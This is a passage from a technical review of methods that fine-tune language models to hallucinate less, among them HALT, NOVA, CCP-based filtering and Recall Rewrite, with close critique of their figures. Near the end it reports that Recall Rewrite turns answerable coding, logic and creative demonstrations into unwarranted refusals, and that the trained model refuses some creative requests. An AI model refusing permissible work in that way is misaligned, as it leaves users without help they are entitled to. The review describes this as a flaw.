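The researchers tested four pretrained models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were Wikipedia-style biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory coding problems. They measured

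correctness = correct fragments / fragments given,

completeness = correct fragments / fragments desired,

and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are.

They also checked the evaluator by hand-marking 300 answers from Llama 3 70B in each domain. In biographies it misjudged an average of 0.27 claims per answer out of 9.58, or about 3%. In medicine it misjudged 0.41 fragments out of 5.26, or about 8%. In mathematics it misplaced the first error by about 0.6 of a step. In code it misjudged 1.14 lines out of 7.85, or about 15%, so a fair number of the coding demonstrations must either contain a mistake or break off too early.

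The table compares F1 after standard fine-tuning on the reference answers (first number) with F1 after HALT (second number). The desired number of fragments here is the number needed for a full answer.

| | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
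| Mistral 7B | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.44 |

HALT scores higher than standard fine-tuning in eight cases, lower in seven and the same in one, with an average advantage of about 0.01. Franzmeyer and colleagues report a 4% average improvement in F1, but that figure compares HALT with their baselines as a group, some of which do much worse than standard fine-tuning. Compared with standard fine-tuning, HALT mostly gains correctness and loses about as much completeness.

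The results look much better under the researchers' other definition of completeness, which sets the desired number of fragments to the number that the pretrained model got right in its own answer. A model is therefore not penalised for omitting what it could not have supplied. HALT is level or ahead in all sixteen cases, and average F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.76. This is arguably the fairer test of whether a model stays within its limits, but it somewhat favours HALT, which trains on this kind of answer with the errors removed.

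One baseline trims answers at random to the length of HALT's, which helps show whether HALT's benefit comes from its choice of cuts or only from shorter answers. On biographies, this baseline scores far below HALT (0.12 against 0.33 for Llama 3 70B on the full-answer measure), so the choice of which claims to cut clearly matters there. In medicine, both average 0.72, and there is no sign that HALT's choice of cuts does anything beyond shortening the answers.

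The second baseline trains a model either to answer in full or to refuse entirely. HALT scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen cases, and the gap is widest in coding, where the all-or-nothing models score between 0.01 and 0.19. When a program has one faulty line near the end, refusing entirely also discards the many good lines before it. Preference training on pairs of biographies ranked by accuracy beat HALT for Mistral but not for Llama 3 8B or Gemma.

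HALT can do little for a model that gets almost nothing right before fine-tuning. Pretrained Gemma wrote 9.6 claims per biography, of which 6.4%, or about 0.6 claims, were correct. Most of its training biographies must have been a single fact or "Unsure from here", so its poor score on biographies isn't surprising.

A side experiment separated the effect of self-written answers from the effect of deletions. The researchers trained each model on the best of five self-written answers, without deleting anything, and compared it with a model trained on the reference answers. Across mathematics, medicine and coding, the reference answers gave higher correctness in ten of twelve comparisons, with an average gap of 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. Since switching to the model's own words slightly lowered correctness, the gains under HALT come from the deletions and the "Unsure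 from here" endings.

### The combined model and what it gives up

HALT's best-known result comes from a single Llama 3 70B model trained on equal parts of all four datasets at the cautious setting, α = 0.4. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% for the same model trained on the reference answers.

The loss of completeness is harder to determine because the paper, revised since 2025, gives three different figures. According to the abstract, the model keeps 53% of the completeness that standard fine-tuning achieves. The introduction gives "51% completeness", and the results section gives an average of 25%. The 53% and 25% figures can both be right if the standard model's completeness was about 47%, which is plausible for a model with 51% correctness. The introduction's 51% is probably a mistake for the abstract's 53%. The 25% figure is the one that matters to a user, because it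 measures how much of a full and correct answer the model supplies.

On these figures, for every 100 fragments that a full set of answers needs, the standard model would give about 92, of which 47 are right and 45 wrong. The HALT model would give about 29, of which 25 are right and 4 wrong. These counts are approximate because they treat the averages as if they came from one large answer. The HALT model would make about 41 fewer errors, but it would also give 22 fewer correct fragments. Most people would accept that trade for a question about drug doses, but they might not for a first draft of a program.

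Franzmeyer and colleagues also offer a variant of HALT for users who want the whole answer, which keeps doubtful fragments and labels them "Uncertain". They tried it on Llama 3 70B in every domain except biographies, where a model could go on adding uncertain claims forever. The correctness of the unlabelled fragments rose about as much as with ordinary HALT, and completeness, counting all fragments, was about the same as after standard fine-tuning. This looks like the better design for code and mathematics, as long as users pay attention to the labels.

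To test whether HALT had made the model less useful in general, the researchers ran a comparison in the style of Alpaca Eval on 578 prompts, with another model as the judge. (The judge is listed as GPT-5 in the main text but GPT-4o mini in the results table.) Llama 3 70B trained with HALT at α = 0.6 beat the base Llama 3 70B in 50.8% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The researchers conclude that HALT does not harm general instruction-following.

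The evidence for that conclusion is thin. All the prompts come from the same four domains, so the comparison contains no stories, summaries or emails. The overall figure also combines very different results across domains. HALT won 66.0% of the biography comparisons, but only 45.4% in mathematics, 45.4% in medicine and 41.8% in coding. Across those last three domains, it had 149 wins and 188 losses, a win rate of 44%, which is a little further below half than chance would usually produce. The judge seems to have favored shorter, more accurate biographies and penalized solutions that stop halfway.

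### Refusal data in Llama 3 and Gemma 4

Developers of large models have used simpler versions of this idea. An early account is in Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes models that are now two years old. Meta's stated principle was that training after pretraining should help a model "know what it knows" and should not try to add knowledge. Its procedure quizzed the model on text from its own pretraining data:

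1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and incorrect, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

The fifth step separates confident errors from vague or evasive replies, because a model that already avoids a question doesn't need to be trained to refuse it. The training is for questions to which the model repeatedly gives a specific wrong answer. Drawing questions from the pretraining data gives Meta an almost unlimited supply with references, and no human has to write anything. It also targets facts that the model has read but not retained.

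A passage from the web may be wrong, so an answer that matches it may still be false. Meta therefore added a small set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. It doesn't report how much the quiz or the labelled examples reduced hallucination.

Unlike HALT, this procedure works on whole answers to short questions. It can teach a model to decline a question about Hollenbeck's birthplace, but it doesn't produce example biographies that keep the facts the model knows and omit the rest.

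Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the practice continues in some form. The Gemma team included data that encourages hedging, refusals and "in-context attribution", which presumably means attributing claims to text in the prompt. They report that this improved factuality metrics without making other metrics worse, but they give no figures and don't explain how they chose which questions the model should refuse. That choice matters because Kang and colleagues found that refusals work as intended only when they are tied to unfamiliar questions.

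## Filtering human answers by the model's confidence

HALT and Evidence Rewrite both replace the human answer with what the pretrained model can produce. The other approach keeps the human answer but removes what the model seems not to know, so it depends on estimating what the model knows. The easiest estimates use the model's confidence, which a developer can measure by how well the model's own answers agree with each other or by the probability it assigns to the words of the human answer.

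A filter can drop whole demonstrations or single claims. Dropping whole demonstrations leaves the remaining answers as people wrote them, but also discards the known facts in the dropped answers. Few long answers would survive a filter that requires the model to know every claim. If a model had a 90% chance of knowing each claim, independently of the others, it would know every claim in an 18-claim answer (about the average length in OASST1) only 15% of the time. Dropping the demonstration about Marta Hollenbeck also leaves the model with no example of how to respond to a name it doesn't recognise.

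Removing individual claims keeps the known facts but leaves gaps in the text. Another model then has to rewrite the answer, which may lose the person's wording and structure.

### Selecting familiar demonstrations with NOVA

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a filter for whole demonstrations. The pretrained model, prompted with a few worked examples, writes ten answers to each instruction, sampled with enough randomness that they can differ. NOVA uses these answers to score how familiar the model is with the instruction and, separately, with the reference answer.

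The instruction score measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning. NOVA represents each answer by the model's internal state at the answer's last token, which is a long list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings should have similar lists. It then treats the ten lists as draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with d dimensions and covariance matrix Σ, and computes the distribution's entropy:

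F_ins(q) = ½ log det Σ + (d/2)(log 2π + 1).

A low value means the answers agree, which Si and colleagues take as a sign that the model knows the subject. The formula can't work as written, because ten points can vary in at most nine directions and Llama 3 8B's internal states have 4,096 dimensions. The determinant is therefore zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A working version has to add a small constant to the variance in each direction, but Si and colleagues don't specify that constant.

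The answer score is simpler. A small language-inference model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the ten answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. NOVA finds the cluster that best matches the reference answer r and computes

F_res(r) = (answers in that cluster) / (all answers sampled).

Suppose the question is when coffee reached Europe, and six of the ten answers say the 16th century, three say the 17th and one says the 15th. A reference answer of "the 16th century" scores 0.6, and one that matches no cluster scores about 0. NOVA then combines the two scores:

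F_familiarity = F_res(r) / F_ins(q).

This works well for short answers but probably less well for long ones. Two accurate histories of coffee that mention different dates don't imply each other, so a long reference answer may score near zero even if the model knows everything in it. In one dataset, the demonstration ranked most familiar is a request for the opposite of "assured", answered with "Doubtful", and the one ranked least familiar is a request for five songs for a summer night's party. A model could know all five songs and still never list the same five twice, so the score partly measures how many good answers an instruction has.

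Si and colleagues found that selecting demonstrations by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions, so they added a quality score. Linguists had revised 3,751 demonstrations, and the researchers trained a small model on those revisions to predict how heavily the linguists would edit a given demonstration. NOVA ranks every demonstration on familiarity and on quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

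### How much of NOVA's gain comes from familiarity

The main experiments fine-tune Llama 3 8B on two versions of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers in the original version, and GPT-4 wrote those in the other. Neither version contains human answers, but both pose the same problem because a stronger model's answers can also include facts that Llama hasn't learned.

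The table gives results for the GPT-4 version. The rival methods select 5% of the data without measuring familiarity. IFD selects by how hard an instruction is to follow, CaR by quality and variety, and Nuggets by how much a demonstration helps on other tasks when used as a worked example. Biography is the set of 500 people, LongFact consists of requests for long descriptions of objects and concepts, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 varied questions, with answers graded by GPT-4.

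| Training data | Biography FActScore | Claims per biography | LongFact score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 41.9 | 32.0 | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| IFD, 5% | 46.7 | 39.2 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| CaR, 5% | 46.9 | 41.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 47.2 | 42.3 | 84.7 | 66.2 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.5 | 33.8 | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, 10% | 48.1 | 32.3 | 86.2 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, 15% | 46.9 | 32.1 | 85.3 | 64.5 |

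A model trained on the 5% of the data that NOVA selected scored 8.6 points higher on biographies than one trained on all of it. The model refused no prompts and made slightly more claims per biography, so it didn't gain accuracy by saying less. It also followed instructions about as well. The same method raised Llama 3 70B's score on biographies by 7.2 points.

However, the three rival methods gained 4.8 to 5.3 points, so a developer could get more than half of NOVA's improvement without measuring familiarity. One likely reason is that training on less data is shorter, and Gekhman and colleagues had found that models fit unknown facts late in training. Three passes over the full set take nearly 10,000 updates to the model's weights, while three passes over 5% take fewer than 500. Si and colleagues didn't test a random 5%, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from shorter training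 alone.

NOVA's lead over its rivals is also partly due to its shorter biographies. The Nuggets model made 42.3 claims per biography, of which about 20 were supported, while the NOVA model made 33.8, of which about 17 were supported. The comparison is fairer on the original Alpaca data, where the two models' biographies are almost equally long, at 17.9 claims for NOVA and 18.3 for Nuggets. There, NOVA scored 50.3 and Nuggets 48.2. That 2.1-point lead is probably a better estimate of what familiarity adds to a good selection method than the headline lead of 8.6 points.

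Si and colleagues' own variations give the idea more support. When they selected 5% of the GPT-4 data on quality alone, the biography score was 43.7, well below the 50.5 for quality and familiarity together. The score was almost the same, 43.6, when they removed the randomness from the ten sampled answers, which makes all ten identical and so destroys most of the familiarity signal. Selecting on familiarity alone gave the highest biography score, 55.6, but MT-Bench fell to 48.6. So familiarity does help identify which demonstrations cause hallucination, but a filter that uses it alone seems to keep mostly simple exercises.

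NOVA also suits some datasets better than others. Removing 95% of the demonstrations still leaves about 2,600 in Alpaca, but would leave only about 170 in OASST1.

### Scoring one claim

To keep part of an answer, a developer needs a confidence score for each claim. An obvious candidate is the probability that the model gives to the claim's words, but not every low probability signals a factual mistake. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can lower this probability: uncertainty about what to discuss next, such as a birthplace or a birth year; uncertainty about how to word something; and uncertainty about the fact itself, the only one of the three that signals a possible factual mistake.

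Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate doubt about the fact. For the word x_j, it is the probability of the word's meaning, given the text so far and given that the model is making this kind of claim:

CCP(x_j) = P(meaning | kind of claim, text so far).

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(meaning and kind of claim | text so far) / P(kind of claim | text so far).

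Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim, so the top of the fraction is just the probability of the meaning. To estimate both parts, they take the model's most probable candidates for the next word, put each into the sentence in turn, and have a language-inference model compare the result with the original. If the new sentence implies the original, the candidate has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate makes the same kind of claim with different content. If it does neither, the candidate belongs to another kind of claim and drops out. This gives

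CCP(x_j) = (total probability of implying words) / (total probability of implying and contradicting words).

Suppose the human answer reads "Hollenbeck was born in Graz", and the pretrained model, having read as far as "in", gives these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to "born in Graz" |
|---|---|---|
| Graz | 0.09 | implies it |
| Gratz (an old spelling) | 0.01 | implies it |
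| Vienna | 0.25 | contradicts it |
| Prague | 0.15 | contradicts it |
| 1893 | 0.20 | neither |
| a (as in "a small town") | 0.30 | neither |

The CCP of "Graz" is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20. The year and the small town don't count because they aren't rival answers to which city she was born in. If Vienna and Prague together had a probability of only 0.01, and the rest of their probability went to years, the CCP would be 0.10 / 0.11 = 0.91, even though the model would still give "Graz" a probability of only 0.10.

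The score for a whole claim C multiplies the word scores and subtracts the result from one:

CCP_claim(C) = 1 − ∏ CCP(x_j), over the words in C.

Function words such as "was" and "in" count as 1. If "born" scores 0.95 and the name scores 1 because the prompt supplies it, the claim scores 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.81.

Because of the subtraction, a high claim score means that the model is uncertain, even though a high word score means that it is confident. Becker and colleagues instead describe the claim score as a likelihood that must exceed a threshold for the claim to count as known. They prepared their data with the original researchers' code, so probably only the description differs. The description here follows the original work.

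Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP detected errors in biographies better than simpler confidence scores did, across seven models and four languages. They designed it to check text the model had just written, not to filter human answers.

### From the score to a filter

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, used CCP to remove unfamiliar claims from human answers. They built the filter to study a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness, by training on the same answers with and without their unfamiliar claims. The method they propose, UNIT, instead leaves the answer whole and appends a note on its uncertain claims. Becker and colleagues call the filter UNIT-cut. It works as follows:

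1. GPT-4o classifies each instruction, and only those that purely seek information go on to the next step.
2. GPT-4o splits the human answer into atomic claims.
3. The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the human answer, and its probabilities give each claim a CCP score.
4. The scores of all claims in the dataset go into one pool. The filter removes every claim above the 75th percentile, which is the most uncertain quarter.
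5. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the remaining claims, and joins them into a fluent answer without adding or omitting any facts.

Wu and colleagues applied this to two datasets. LFRQA has 14,016 human-written answers to questions, averaging 8.6 claims each, and LIMA has 1,022 carefully chosen demonstrations, averaging 44.4 claims each. Only 171 of LIMA's instructions purely seek information, so the other five sixths of its demonstrations stayed unchanged.

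The same threshold applies to the whole dataset, so an answer about a famous subject may keep all its claims while Hollenbeck's biography loses almost all of them. This is sensible, but the last step handles the biography badly because the prompt for GPT-4o has no option to refuse. If the only remaining fact is that lanolin is a wax from sheep's wool, GPT-4o has to turn it into a reply to a request for her life story. The prompt also leaves out the original answer, so the human writer's phrasing is lost, along with any advice or opinion that the splitting step didn't list as a claim.

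### How well confidence tracks knowledge

Wu and colleagues tested the signal on claims that their fine-tuned models made about people and other named things. They searched for the threshold that best separated true claims from false ones and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false claims it flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged. The best result in any setting was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

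In a text with 50 true claims and 50 false ones, a threshold that classifies 62% of each kind correctly will flag 31 false claims and 19 true ones. The researchers chose this threshold using the test answers, so a developer who has to set one in advance would probably do worse.

The 62% on Wu and colleagues' test doesn't measure how well the filter separates known claims from unknown ones in human answers. Even a perfect measure of knowledge would fall short of 100% on that test, because models are confident in some false claims and get some true ones right by guessing. Still, 62% is low enough that there is little reason to trust the score on any particular claim.

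Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, which tested several confidence scores on 16 models in four European languages. CCP did best overall, but even when it flagged only the most suspicious claims, enough to catch at most a fifth of the errors, an average of only 69% of the flagged claims were wrong. In one example, CCP flags several correct claims along with the only error among nine claims, a price. The paper's own score reached 78% in the same test and runs at least eight times as fast. Speed matters less for a filter, which processes the training data only once, but fewer false alarms would mean losing fewer correct facts.

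Some of the weakness comes from wording. CCP multiplies the scores of a claim's words and subtracts the product from one to get the claim's uncertainty, so a long claim looks less familiar than a short one. Three content words that score 0.9 each give an uncertainty of 0.27, and ten give 0.65, though the model's confidence in each word is the same. The language-inference model may also treat a harmless rewording as a contradiction. CCP ignores function words, and the standard list that Fadeeva and colleagues used includes "not", "before" and "after", so a model's uncertainty about whether Hollenbeck moved to Vienna before or after the war wouldn't count.

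A claim's position affects its score because the model scores each word based on everything before it. If the human answer has already called Hollenbeck "a Styrian chemist", Graz is easy to guess as her birthplace because it is the capital of Styria, so the claim looks known. The same claim in the opening sentence would look unknown. Human answers are also harder to score because a person may choose a word that the model ranks far down its list, even for a fact it knows well, whereas a word the model generated itself is always among the candidates that CCP examines.

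Becker and colleagues point out that CCP also misses knowledge that an answer relies on but doesn't state. For example, a haiku can pass the filter even if the model doesn't know the rules of the form.

### Always removing a quarter

Even with a perfect confidence score, a developer would still have to choose a cutoff. A cutoff at the 75th percentile removes a quarter of the claims however much the model knows, although a better model should need less filtering. If the ranking is perfect and a strong model knows 95 of every 100 claims, the filter removes the 5 unknown claims and 20 known ones. If a weak model knows only 40, the filter removes 25 of the 60 unknown claims, so nearly half the claims that remain are still unknown.

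The filter's thresholds differ considerably between the two datasets. Wu and colleagues list them as negative numbers, apparently because their code leaves out the "1 −" in the formula. If so, the filter removes a claim from LIMA if the product of its word scores is below about 0.037, but from LFRQA only if the product is below about 0.0025. Filtering each dataset separately would then remove a claim with a product of 0.01 from LIMA but keep it in LFRQA, although the model is equally confident in both cases.

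Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the 75th percentile may not suit every subject. They chose not to tune it on the test subjects, because they wanted to see how well the training carried over to unfamiliar ones. A fixed cut-off on the score would let a stronger model keep more of its data. But deciding which score means "known" would still require checking a sample of claims in some other way, most directly by asking the model about them.

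## Rewriting human answers after quizzing the model

In Recall Rewrite, the main method that Becker and colleagues propose, a developer turns each claim in a human answer into five quiz questions, asks the pretrained model those questions, and cuts the claim if the model's replies don't reliably contain it. The method needs no outside evidence, unlike Evidence Rewrite, and it doesn't depend on the probability of particular words, as UNIT-cut does.

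### The quiz

Only the quiz answers come from the pretrained model. GPT-5 mini, a stronger OpenAI model, does the rest of the work:

1. GPT-5 mini reads an instruction with its human answer and lists everything a student would have to learn in order to write that answer. The list includes knowledge that the answer never states, such as the keyword that begins a function in Python.
2. It decides whether each item would make a fair trivia question, meaning a specific fact that is true on its own and that a person would have to learn. Opinions, common sense and remarks that depend on the conversation don't qualify, and the method keeps them without a quiz.
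3. For every other claim, it writes five questions. Each has to make sense alone, give no hint of the answer, and call for every part of the claim.
4. The pretrained model answers each question twice. Its prompt contains five sample questions with answers, but not the claim or the original conversation.
5. GPT-5 mini compares each of the ten answers with the claim. An answer "entails" the claim if it states every part of it, "contradicts" the claim if it conflicts with any part, and is otherwise "unrelated".
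6. A fixed rule uses these labels to classify the claim as known or unknown.
7. GPT-5 mini receives the human answer with a list of its unknown claims, and removes them with the smallest edits it can. If too little is left to answer the instruction, it returns the sentence "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

The last step keeps much more of the human writer's style than UNIT-cut does, because GPT-5 mini edits the original text.

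In the second step, the prompt tells GPT-5 mini to reject a claim if it can't ask about it without giving the answer away, and to reject it when in doubt. Rejected claims stay in the training data, so the data probably still includes some facts that the model doesn't know but that were hard to turn into questions.

### What the rule guards against

For question j, let e_j be the number of its two answers that entail the claim and d_j the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

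#{j : e_j ≥ 1} ≥ 2 and #{j : d_j ≥ 1} ≤ 2,

where # means "the number of questions for which". At least two of the five questions must produce an entailing answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. A question whose two answers disagree can count towards both totals.

The first condition guards against questions that give too much away. When asked "In which city, the capital of Styria, was Marta Hollenbeck born?", a model that has learned nothing about her can still answer Graz. A second question without the hint is much harder to answer correctly by luck.

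The second condition removes claims that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on many others. It allows two contradicted questions because some questions are too vague. If Hollenbeck had studied in two cities, a question about where she studied would have two correct answers, and the grader might mark one of them as a contradiction.

A simple case shows how strict the rule is. Suppose every answer either entails the claim or contradicts it, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. To have at most two contradicted questions, the model must get both answers right on at least three questions, which also satisfies the first condition. The claim therefore passes with probability

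Σ C(5, i) (p²)ⁱ (1 − p²)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 3 to 5.

This is 95% for p = 0.9, 10% for p = 0.5 and about one in 100,000 for p = 0.1, so a wild guess has almost no chance.

A guess that the model favours has a better chance of passing the quiz, because Becker and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers likelier. In effect, this squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives Graz a 40% chance and six other towns 10% each. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the claim would pass about 3% of the time. At 0.5, Graz comes up in 73% of answers and the claim passes about 55% of the time, though the model has no better evidence about Hollenbeck.

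### Three rewritten answers

The human answer on dark matter gives the 85% share, but the model answered 27% all ten times. This claim fails both conditions because none of its questions are entailed and five are contradicted. The model did well on the other seven claims in the quiz, with at least eight of ten answers entailing each. The new training answer keeps only the opening sentence, which calls dark matter a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field.

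The deleted claim is true, but Becker and colleagues count deleting it as a success because they aim to match what the model can recall. The model's figure of 27% doesn't enter the training data either. The researchers use the quiz answers only to decide what to cut, so one of the model's false beliefs can enter the data only if the human writer shared it.

The model credited the song lyrics in one question to U2. They are from "Dear Prudence", and in another part of the quiz all ten answers confirmed that this song is by the Beatles, so the model can identify the song's band but doesn't connect these lines with the song. Removing the title and the writer, John Lennon, from the human answer leaves nothing that answers the user, so the model trains on a refusal.

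Sometimes the rewriting model replaces a fact with something vaguer. One user asked how much wood a woodchuck would chuck, and the human answer said that a groundhog eats up to a pound of vegetation a day, so it would chuck a pound of wood. The quizzed model contradicted the figure in all ten of its answers, so GPT-5 mini changed it to "a modest amount" in both places. Becker and colleagues count this as a success too, since the edit is consistent, but developers may not want a model to learn to give vague answers when it doesn't know a number.

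### Yield and cost

The researchers applied the method to 3,467 OASST1 demonstrations, once for Qwen3 4B and once for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-5 mini judged that 24,448 of the 64,301 claims in the human answers needed no stored knowledge. The researchers quizzed the models on the other 39,853.

| | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that entail the claim | 62.5% | 70.6% |
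| Answers that are unrelated to it | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| Answers that contradict it | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| Quizzed claims kept | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Demonstrations turned into refusals | 302 | 292 |

OLMo's answers entailed the claims noticeably more often, but OLMo kept only slightly more claims. Its answers were less often unrelated to the claims but more often contradicted them, and contradictions count against a claim.

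For Qwen, the method removed 8,199 claims. The 3,165 answers that didn't become refusals shrank from an average of 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 1,127 of them lost no claims. The method therefore changes these answers less than methods that replace the whole answer. It also seems to remove claims in roughly the right places, because Qwen knew 81.7% of the quizzed claims in these answers and only 60.9% in those that became refusals.

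The API fees for Qwen were $43.98, including $27.64 for writing questions and $10.92 for grading. This is about 1.3 cents per demonstration, so a million similar ones would cost around $12,700. The fees don't cover the pretrained model's nearly 400,000 quiz answers, which a developer would generate on their own hardware. Becker and colleagues think the method is better suited to diagnosis than to preparing very large datasets, and that large-scale use will need a cheaper way to estimate what a model knows.

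### Choosing how strict to be

The two conditions can be stricter or looser. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen on data from five versions of the rule, with exactly 100 refusals in each dataset so that differences in refusal count wouldn't affect the comparison. The table gives the number, then the share, of claims that evidence supported across 500 test prompts.

| Rule | Quizzed claims kept | WildHallucinations | Biography |
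|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7% | 6,877 (80.5%) | 3,870 (43.2%) |
| One entailed question is enough | 83.2% | 6,603 (80.9%) | 3,854 (43.0%) |
| Standard rule | 79.4% | 6,006 (82.8%) | 2,989 (43.9%) |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 5,312 (84.3%) | 2,802 (49.3%) |
| Three questions with both answers entailing | 53.6% | 5,206 (82.3%) | 3,198 (49.8%) |

A developer can generally trade coverage for accuracy by using stricter rules, which give a model that states fewer true facts but is right more often when it answers.

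The standard rule is a sensible compromise on WildHallucinations, but less so on Biography. On Biography, the strictest rule produced more supported claims than the standard rule, and a higher share of its claims were supported, although it discarded nearly half the quizzed claims. Dropping the limit on contradictions produced 29% more supported claims than the standard rule and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

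The strictest rule left 2,781 full answers, averaging 13.9 claims each, while the loosest left 3,273, averaging 16.9. Shorter training answers could explain part of the lost coverage, regardless of which claims the rule removed.

Both looser rules produced fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut, with no better accuracy, so a developer who mainly wants coverage has little reason to quiz the model.

### Questions that miss the point

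Some claims fail because of how GPT-5 mini writes or grades the quiz. One human answer correctly says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Another claim from the same answer already covers Warsaw being the capital, so this one adds only the year. But the prompt requires every question to cover the whole claim, and all five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten quiz answers gave 1596, but three named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin). As a result, three questions were marked as contradicted, one more than the rule allows.

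The method therefore removed a claim that seven answers entailed. It kept an almost identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, even though only four answers entailed it and six were unrelated. The questions for that claim mentioned Kraków as the old capital, which made it easier to name the right city. For 392 of the removed claims (4.8%), at least six of the ten answers entailed the claim.

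A larger group, 1,575 claims or 19.2% of those removed, failed even though no answer contradicted them. One was the claim that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. Two of the ten answers entailed it, but both must have come from the same question, because the claim would have been kept if answers to two different questions had entailed it. The other eight described "language models" or similar systems without the word "large", so the strict grader marked them as unrelated.

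Not all 1,575 removals are mistakes, since a model that lacks a fact may well give a vague answer. But in these cases there was no sign in the quiz answers of a conflicting belief. A follow-up question might have resolved some of them.

### Edits that go too far

The rewriting model can also remove claims that passed the quiz. The claim about large language models came from a short description of ChatGPT. When GPT-5 mini removed that claim, it also dropped a sentence about translation and answering questions, even though every claim in that sentence had passed.

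In another case, a user typed the opening of Haddaway's "What Is Love", and the human answer asked whether they wanted to know more about that song. The model failed the questions on the title, the singer and the year. The rewritten answer still asks whether the user wants to know more about "the song" but no longer identifies it.

Rewriting code causes a different problem, because the training answer can end up with a program that neither the human writer nor the pretrained model produced. In one case, a human answer fixed a user's Rust program with a match expression, which chooses between cases. The pretrained model failed the quiz on one claim about match expressions, so GPT-5 mini rewrote the program with if and else instead.

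Such heavy edits are uncommon. The median rewritten answer, leaving out refusals, keeps 97% of the original's characters.

### Refusals without a good reason

In seven of the 302 refusals, the method had removed nothing. In one case, a user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The human answer correctly said no. Four of its five claims were simple logic that needed no quiz, and the model passed the quiz on the fifth, but GPT-5 mini still judged the information insufficient.

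In 114 of the 302 refusals, the model had failed at most a quarter of the quizzed claims, and 64 of these 114 answers contain code. Overall, code appears in 95 of the refusals (31%) and 434 of the 3,165 other answers (14%), so the method refused 18% of the demonstrations with code and 7% of the rest.

One typical case is a short Python program that generates Tribonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. The model passed the quiz on 15 of 16 claims. It failed on the claim that a sequence index is a non-negative integer, because some answers started counting from one and others extended the sequence to negative positions. The training answer became a refusal, although neither choice affects the program.

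A likely reason is that the first step lists background knowledge as well as stated facts. The rewriting model can cut a sentence about dark matter, but it can't cut a rule of Python from a program that relies on it. It can only leave the program unchanged, write a different one or refuse. Creative requests have the same problem, and the training data includes refusals to tell a funny joke and to draw a cat in a hat using text. The trained model also refuses some creative requests.

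Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has been removed. This is worth doing, but it would fix only seven cases. A developer would probably gain more by keeping the original answer whenever the removed claim doesn't appear in it, although that would give up the attempt to cover unstated knowledge.

Many of these failures come from GPT-5 mini. The method relies on it at nearly every stage to determine what counts as knowledge, what to ask, which answers pass and when to refuse, so replacing it could produce a different dataset from the same pretrained model and human answers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing several models in this role or having people check the results.

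### What a failed quiz shows

Even a well-designed quiz measures whether a model can recall a fact, which isn't quite the same as whether the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the text, two in the direction Wikipedia states the fact and two in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answered each question eight times and had to get most of the gradable answers right.

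Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately. When models trained to reason could do so before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

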